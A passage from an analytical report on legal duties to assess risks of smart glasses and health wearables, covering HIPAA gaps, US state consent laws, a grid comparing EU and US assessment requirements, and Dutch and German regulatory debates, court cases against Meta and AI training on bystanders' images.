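HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law in the US, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that work for them. It doesn't normally cover a company that sells watches to consumers, though many Americans assume that federal law protects their health data wherever it is. If a wearer shows a heart alert to a doctor, HIPAA protects the copy in the doctor's records but not the original in the maker's app.

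The Federal Trade Commission can act against a maker that deceives its customers. Its rule on health breaches also requires many health apps to notify users after an unauthorised disclosure. These powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong, as does general product safety law. A maker must report a serious hazard it learns of, but usually doesn't have to analyse a product for adults in advance.

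State laws fill some of the gaps, mostly by requiring consent:

- Washington requires consent for many uses of consumer health data, and its definition includes health facts that a company infers from other data. A shop that worked out from step counts who was pregnant could fall under it.
- Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. This protects bystanders as well as customers, and people can sue.
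- Several states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before somebody records it. This applies to the wearer.

California also requires a written assessment. Under rules in force since January 2026, a business above a certain size must weigh the risks and benefits before it processes sensitive personal information, which includes health data and biometric data used for identification. The business has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026, and it must update an assessment within 45 days of a material change. A picture of a stranger isn't automatically sensitive information, so an ordinary question to the assistant might not require an assessment. Many other states require similar assessments of high-risk data use.

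### Who has to assess what

In the grid below, "nobody" means that the law requires no assessment in advance, though the harm itself may still be illegal. The entries assume a private owner and one maker for both devices.

| Rules | Wearer's privacy | Bystanders | Wrong advice | Functions changed after sale | Data combined across devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Maker and cloud company | The same companies, but nobody for files that an exempt wearer keeps | Nobody, unless the error involves personal data | The same companies, if the risk changes | Whichever company combines the data |
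| AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 | Maker, for the watch | Maker, if the glasses identify strangers | Maker, for the watch; nobody for the assistant | Maker, for high-risk functions | Maker, within a high-risk system |
| Medical-device law, EU and US | Maker, for the watch's security | Maker, for injuries from the watch | Maker, for the watch; nobody for the assistant | Maker, for the watch | Maker, if the watch's medical function uses the data |
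| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Maker, for security | Maker, for security | Nobody | Maker, for security | Maker, for secure connections |
| EU general product safety | Nobody | Unclear | Maker, if the advice could injure someone | Maker, if the change affects safety | Maker, if the combination affects safety |
| US federal privacy law | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| California's privacy rules | Maker, for sensitive data | Maker, for sensitive data | Nobody | Maker, within 45 days | Maker, for sensitive data |

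Legal requirements cover wrong advice least thoroughly and the wearer's privacy most thoroughly, at least in Europe. The risk of a false heart alert gets an independent review in both the EU and the United States. The risk that an assistant reads "take one tablet" as "take four" gets at most the maker's own safety analysis in the EU, and may not get even that in the United States. This difference depends more on the maker's statement of intended use than on the danger to the wearer.

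The bystander column covers less than its number of entries suggests, because most of them concern data that a company handles. If a wearer films a former partner using the button on the glasses and keeps the video on a phone, no company needs to receive it. The wearer may be committing a crime, but no entry clearly requires anyone to consider that possibility before the glasses go on sale, even though an assessor can expect the gravest harm in such cases.

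The law mostly depends on someone noticing when a function changes after the sale. The maker must review its DPIA when the risk changes, and asking test questions every night to detect a new cloud model would help it meet that duty.

Companies can each assess their own data and still miss the risk of combining data from several devices. Poland's regulator, UODO, lists combining glasses data with other information among the main risks. Suppose one company receives heart alerts from the watch and another receives pictures from somebody else's glasses. Each could honestly find its own data fairly harmless. If a third company buys both sets and matches them by time and place, it must assess the result under the GDPR, but the first two may have released the data by then. In the United States, the duty to assess it would depend on the state and the type of data.

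The maker of the invented product can use the grid as a list of the work that the law leaves to the maker's judgement. Existing methods can handle most of the cells marked "nobody" for the glasses, such as staged emergencies to test for wrong advice and a misuse form to assess secret filming.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

European politicians and campaigners disagree about whether the EU needs new rules or better enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has expressed confidence in the existing rules. Soares reports that she also said the glasses must comply with EU law despite their benefits for medicine and disabled people. The five countries that have asked for a common EU position, including France and Germany, are worried partly about gaps in the protection of bystanders.

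BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, also calls on the EU to assess the risks of smart glasses and strengthen the safeguards. It made the request in *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*, a letter of 22 October to the EDPB's chair and two commissioners, including Virkkunen.

The Commission has a point about companies that process bystanders' data, because the GDPR already applies to them and regulators can order them to stop. Its case is much weaker when the maker receives no data and the wearer claims the household exemption. More GDPR enforcement would do little for a bystander in that situation, but a technical standard for the camera would help because it applies no matter who ends up with the video.

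#### The Netherlands

After testing six pairs of glasses, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) advised consumers not to buy them for now, urged makers to take the law into account in their designs and encouraged venues to ban them. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom considers this far too little and wants the glasses off the market. Its *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) points out that the AP itself called the risks very large and had said two months earlier that filming others with the glasses is almost always prohibited. The group argues that consumers can get product reviews elsewhere, and that the AP's job is to enforce privacy law.

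A ban would be legally difficult for the AP. The GDPR lets a regulator order a company to stop processing data, but gives it no general power to remove a product from shops. Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish regulator normally leads cross-border cases against it, and the AP can act alone only in limited or urgent cases. A ban would also affect blind wearers and people who use the glasses only for music. These are reasonable objections to banning the whole category, but less convincing reasons not to act against a particular maker whose glasses send data to a country its privacy statement doesn't list.

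The courts may decide sooner. On 26 November, Dutch groups including Consumentenbond asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is expected by 24 December.

#### Germany

German law bans products that pass for everyday objects and are particularly suited to recording people unnoticed. In 2017, the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of this law against Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone. Köver (2026) explains in *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses* that the agency sees no grounds for banning glasses like Meta's, because a light indicates when they are recording. Hamburg's regulator examined the light and found it hard to see. The two authorities effectively disagree about this safeguard, which anyone could test with volunteers.

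On 20 November, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, proposed that the law instead cover any device technically capable of recording unnoticed. Köver expects this would ban many of the popular models. The Bundesrat also wants EU-wide technical requirements that stop people from covering or disabling the safeguards, and an exception for people who need the glasses as an assistive device.

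The proposed test is clearer for an assessor than the current one in an important respect, because whether a sticker defeats the light is a matter of fact, while "particularly suited" is open to argument. But a test based on capability alone would cover too much, since a phone in a shirt pocket can also record unnoticed. Lawmakers would need to explain why glasses are different, perhaps by referring to products that people can't recognise as cameras.

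The proposal is far from becoming law. On 12 November, the Bundestag's *Abgeordnete sehen Regelungsbedarf bei Smart Glasses* (2026) reported that the parliamentary groups saw a need for regulation but nobody had yet put forward a specific change to the law. Members of three parties want to make secret filming harder without banning the glasses, according to *Rufe nach strengeren Regeln für Smart Glasses* (2026). Bitkom takes a similar position for the industry in *Träger von Smart Glasses nicht unter Generalverdacht stellen* (2026). Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Fast 200.000 Unterschriften gegen Spanner-Brillen* (2026) describes a petition with almost 200,000 signatures to ban glasses that allow secret recording.

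People seem to want both smart glasses and protection from them. In a representative survey for Bitkom, 43% of people in Germany aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% didn't want others to film them with such glasses. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some of the people who had used the glasses or would like to must also object to being filmed with them. A clearly visible recording signal was important to 82%.

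The Federation of German Consumer Organisations has taken a narrower approach than seeking a ban. As Soares reports, it took Ray-Ban to court on 24 November for not telling buyers that they could break privacy rules by using the glasses in public. A separate action against Meta concerns advertising that the federation considers misleading. If the federation wins, makers might have to print a warning on the box. That would be fair to buyers, but makers would still have their own duties to bystanders, and a person who wants to film secretly will ignore the warning.

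In the United States, the pressure has been more informal. Senators have questioned Meta about its glasses, but their questions don't create a duty to assess a product. Unless Congress passes a law, makers there will mostly have to follow the strictest state rules or write a separate assessment for each state.

#### Training AI on bystanders

Regulators are interpreting the GDPR strictly for glasses, but EU governments want to relax part of it for AI. The proposed changes would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI models. The Commission's version gave people an unconditional right to object. In October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, removed that right from its version. People would then have only the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which a company can sometimes override.

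Even an unconditional right to object would have limited value for bystanders. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, HateAid's managing director, told Soares, "The first hurdle is: Do you know that you are filmed?" People who don't know about a picture can't object to its use, and those who find out can hardly prove that a company trained a model on it.

The changes are not yet law, and it is unclear how much they would help makers of glasses. A company that relies on legitimate interest still has to weigh it against the interests of the people in the pictures. According to Rijo, the EDPB has said this interest would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training on data from glasses. Hamburg's regulator also rejects the comparison with a 2025 court ruling in Cologne that let Meta train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Those users had published the posts themselves and had been told by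 Meta how to object, unlike passers-by recorded by glasses.

The maker of the invented glasses could avoid the problem by training on pictures from paid volunteers instead of the assistant's pictures. It would get fewer and less varied pictures, and the assistant might improve more slowly. But the maker wouldn't have to remove strangers' faces from a trained model if a court later ruled that it had no right to use them.
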